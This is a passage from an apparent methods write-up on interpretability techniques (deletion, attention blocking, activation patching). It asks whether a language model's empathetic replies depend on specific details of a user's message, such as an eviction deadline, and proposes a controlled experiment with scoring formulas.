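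Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. Without the eviction notice, "I don't know how to tell the kids" seems to be about the user's back. A better method is to replace the eviction sentence with one that fits as naturally, such as "Today I got a layoff notice." The message still contains bad news, but the user stands to lose a job rather than a home.

Even then, the score covers only the exact words the model wrote. If removing a sentence leads the model to express the same concern differently, the original words become less likely although the concern hasn't changed. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) partly avoids this by measuring how much the probabilities of all possible next words change when a sentence is removed. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) has the model write a new reply to the shortened input and compares its meaning with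 that of the original reply. This comparison also works for closed models whose probabilities aren't available.

### Blocking attention

Researchers can also leave the message intact and prevent the model from using part of it. For each token it processes, an attention head gives every available token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. To block a word, researchers set its score to minus infinity before the model converts scores to weights. The word's weight becomes zero, and the other weights increase proportionally so that the total is still 1. For example, blocking the first of three words changes weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

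Looking at attention weights is much easier than testing deletions, but the weights are unreliable evidence. Attention heads have different functions, so a large weight in one head may have little effect on the reply. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which a model lists the distances of three field goals from a match report. One head gave high weights to those three numbers, while two others gave high weights to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging over all heads worked well for some models and badly for others. The weights became useful only after the researchers learned how far to trust each head by comparing its weights with the effects of actual deletions.

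Blocking changes the computation directly, but information about the blocked words can still reach the reply through later words. In the eviction message, "tell the kids" comes after "eviction notice", so it may already carry information about the notice by the time the reply begins. If researchers block only the reply's access to "eviction notice", the model can still get the gist from "tell the kids".

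*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) shows that an indirect route can almost fully replace the direct one in a model that answers questions about images. To answer, the model had to use a word naming a shape. With only the direct route from that word to the last token before the answer blocked, the model gave the same answer in 99.7% of cases. With only the route through the tokens in between blocked, it did so in 90.6%. When no later token could use the word, this fell to 25.3%. Either partial test alone would have suggested that the word hardly mattered.

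Blocking only some layers can fail for a similar reason. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), blocking access to a trigger phrase in the late layers had no effect, because the model had already picked up the information in earlier layers.

To rule out indirect paths through other tokens, researchers would have to stop every later token, in both the message and the reply, from attending to the notice at any layer. But then the model processes "I don't know how to tell the kids" without any information about the eviction, much as if the sentence about the notice had been deleted. This stricter version therefore loses part of blocking's main advantage, although the message keeps its length and word order.

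Any blocking disturbs the model somewhat, so blocking experiments need controls. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, blocked a model's final answer from using a question about an image, and as a control blocked a random stretch of text of the same length. When the question came after the image, blocking it lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the random text. When the question came before the image, blocking it made no difference, even though the question had changed how the model represented the image. As a control, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers, and *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks a matched connection that should be irrelevant. Blocking "since March" would be a good control for the eviction message.

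*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), the study closest to what empathy research needs, blocked all attention to one sentence of a model's mathematical reasoning and measured how much the predictions changed in each later sentence. The same procedure could measure how much each of the user's sentences affects each sentence of the reply. A stock reply would show large changes only where it repeats the user.

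Bogdan and colleagues worried that blocking might make the model behave unnaturally, so they compared the results with those of a second method, in which the model rewrote its reasoning from a given sentence onwards. The two methods agreed in direction in 19 of 20 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The methods measure somewhat different things, since rewriting also captures indirect effects. Still, a single number in such a table would be weak evidence without a second method to support it.

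Percentages can mislead here too, so absolute changes are the better guide. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports the effect of blocking as a percentage of the answer's original log-probability per token, and cautions that the same change looks larger for a more confident model. Sympathetic phrases are often very predictable, so percentages can exaggerate the effect on them. Suppose blocking lowers the log-probability of "That sounds really hard" from −0.10 to −0.15 per token and that of the advice from −1.0 to −1.4. The sympathetic phrase changes by 50% and the advice by 40%, but the advice changes eight times as much in absolute terms.

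### Patching between two messages

Activation patching copies internal activity from a run on one message into a run on another. Suppose the user adds either "We have nine days to leave" or "We have ninety days to leave." With nine days, a fitting reply might be "Ring a housing adviser today." With ninety, it might be "You have time to look at your options first." Following the procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out, researchers would:

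1. run the model on the nine-day message and save its activity
2. run it on the ninety-day message, but overwrite the activity at one layer and token with the saved activity
3. measure how far the advice moves towards urgency
4. repeat this for other layers and tokens.

Let *F* be the log-probability of the urgent advice minus that of the relaxed advice. The share of the difference that a patch restores is

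(*F*patched − *F*ninety) / (*F*nine − *F*ninety).

If *F* is 4 for the nine-day message, −2 for the ninety-day message and 1 after patching, the patch has restored half of the difference.

Comparing the two unpatched runs is enough to show whether the deadline affects the advice, and patching can then show where in the model this happens. Patching the number itself before the first layer is the same as changing it in the prompt, so it trivially restores the whole effect. Patching the last token before the reply is more informative. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion readings at that token changed with the dose of a drug. If patching it made the advice more urgent, the activity there would carry something about the deadline that the model uses in its advice.

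The direction of copying matters when the message is redundant. If it says both "nine days" and "by next Friday", making one less urgent may change nothing, because the other is enough. Making one mention urgent in an otherwise relaxed message could reveal the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying activity into a run that lacks a behaviour tests whether the activity is sufficient to produce it, while disrupting a run that has the behaviour tests whether the activity is necessary. Models can also compensate for damage. In one study Heimersheim and Nanda cite, other components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, so the disrupted part would have looked less than a third as important as it was.

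Copying is a rival explanation here too. A patch could make the reply mention nine days while leaving the advice unchanged, so researchers should score the number and the advice separately. For this reason, the two pieces of advice above contain no number.

The messages must also line up token by token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes pairs with different numbers of tokens because their positions don't correspond. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends exchanging matched tokens, and reports tentative evidence that some other ways of corrupting a prompt make models behave unusually. Patched activity can also fall outside the model's normal range and produce spurious effects. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags such cases by measuring how far the patched activity is from a sample of normal activity.

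### Patching studies of emotional replies

Venkatesh also used the trios of good, bad and neutral news for patching, copying activity from the good-news and bad-news messages into the neutral ones. Copying from bad-news messages had the strongest effect 14% to 27% of the way through the layers, and copying from good-news messages 53% to 66%. Venkatesh suggests that words like "rejected" may be easy to detect in early layers, while good news needs more context.

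The score covers only the first word of the reply, so it can't show whether any later advice depends on the news. The neutral messages also differ from the others in several words and often in length. Venkatesh padded the shorter message at the beginning, which lines up the shared ending but not necessarily the words before it. This makes it harder to tell what a patch at an earlier position changed.

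Chebrolu and colleagues used a faster approximation called attribution patching to decide where to steer Llama 3.1-8B towards empathy. Each of their prompts ends just before a one-word completion. In one, floods have destroyed entire villages, and the empathic completion is "devastating". In another, a child was killed in protests, and the unempathic completion is "fine". The two prompts share almost no words, and both describe tragedies, so "fine" would be wrong for either. This contrast may help to locate a caring tone, but it can't isolate a detail that ought to change the concern.

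Scoring a single word is convenient but too narrow for tracing expressed concern, because concern for someone facing eviction may show only in what the reply recommends three sentences later. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the same objection for behaviours such as following instructions, where single tokens don't show whether the model has formed and maintained the right state.

### One experiment that combines the methods

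A combined experiment could use a few dozen pairs like the nine-day and ninety-day messages. Before collecting any replies, the researchers would write down how each detail should change the appraisal or advice. They would also make two control versions of every message. One would reword the deadline, such as "a week and two days" for "nine days", and the other would change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as "since March" to "since April".

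The model would then write perhaps 20 replies to each version. Annotators who didn't know which version a reply answered would remove every restatement of the user's facts, as in the stricter form of the matching test. Let *a*₉ and *a*₉₀ be the remaining appraisal and advice from replies to the two messages, *m*₉ and *m*₉₀. The researchers would score each under both messages and combine the scores as in the earlier control that pairs replies with the wrong message:

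*T* = log *P*(*a*₉ | *m*₉) − log *P*(*a*₉ | *m*₉₀) + log *P*(*a*₉₀ | *m*₉₀) − log *P*(*a*₉₀ | *m*₉).

*T* is again zero if the deadline makes no difference. But even a harmless rewording will usually give an average *T* above zero, because text tends to be more likely under the message that produced it. An effect of the deadline would therefore show up as a clearly larger *T* than the two control changes give. Raters who don't know which message produced each piece of advice would also judge which message it suits better.

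Next, the researchers would block all later tokens from attending to the deadline, do the same for "since March" as a control, and patch activity between the two messages. These steps require access to the model's internals, so outsiders could run them only on open models. For closed models, outsiders could still compare new replies and collect the ratings.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| *T* is clearly larger for the deadline than for the control changes, and raters match the advice to the right message | Evidence of tracking |
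| Blocking the deadline removes the difference in advice, and patching shifts the advice the expected way | Further evidence that the advice depends on those words |
| Replies repeat the right number, but *T* is no larger than for the control changes | Copying, and evidence against tracking |
| *T* is large, but raters find that the advice suits both messages equally well or fits the wrong one | The model is sensitive to the deadline but doesn't respond fittingly |
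| *T* is small for one mention of the deadline but large when every mention changes | Redundancy had hidden the dependence |

A negative result would mean little if the method couldn't detect tracking. The researchers could check this by instructing the model to recommend ringing an adviser today whenever a deadline is less than two weeks away, then sampling replies to confirm that it follows the instruction. The advice would then depend on the deadline. If *T* were still no higher than for the control changes, the researchers would need a better test before concluding that the model's ordinary advice is generic.
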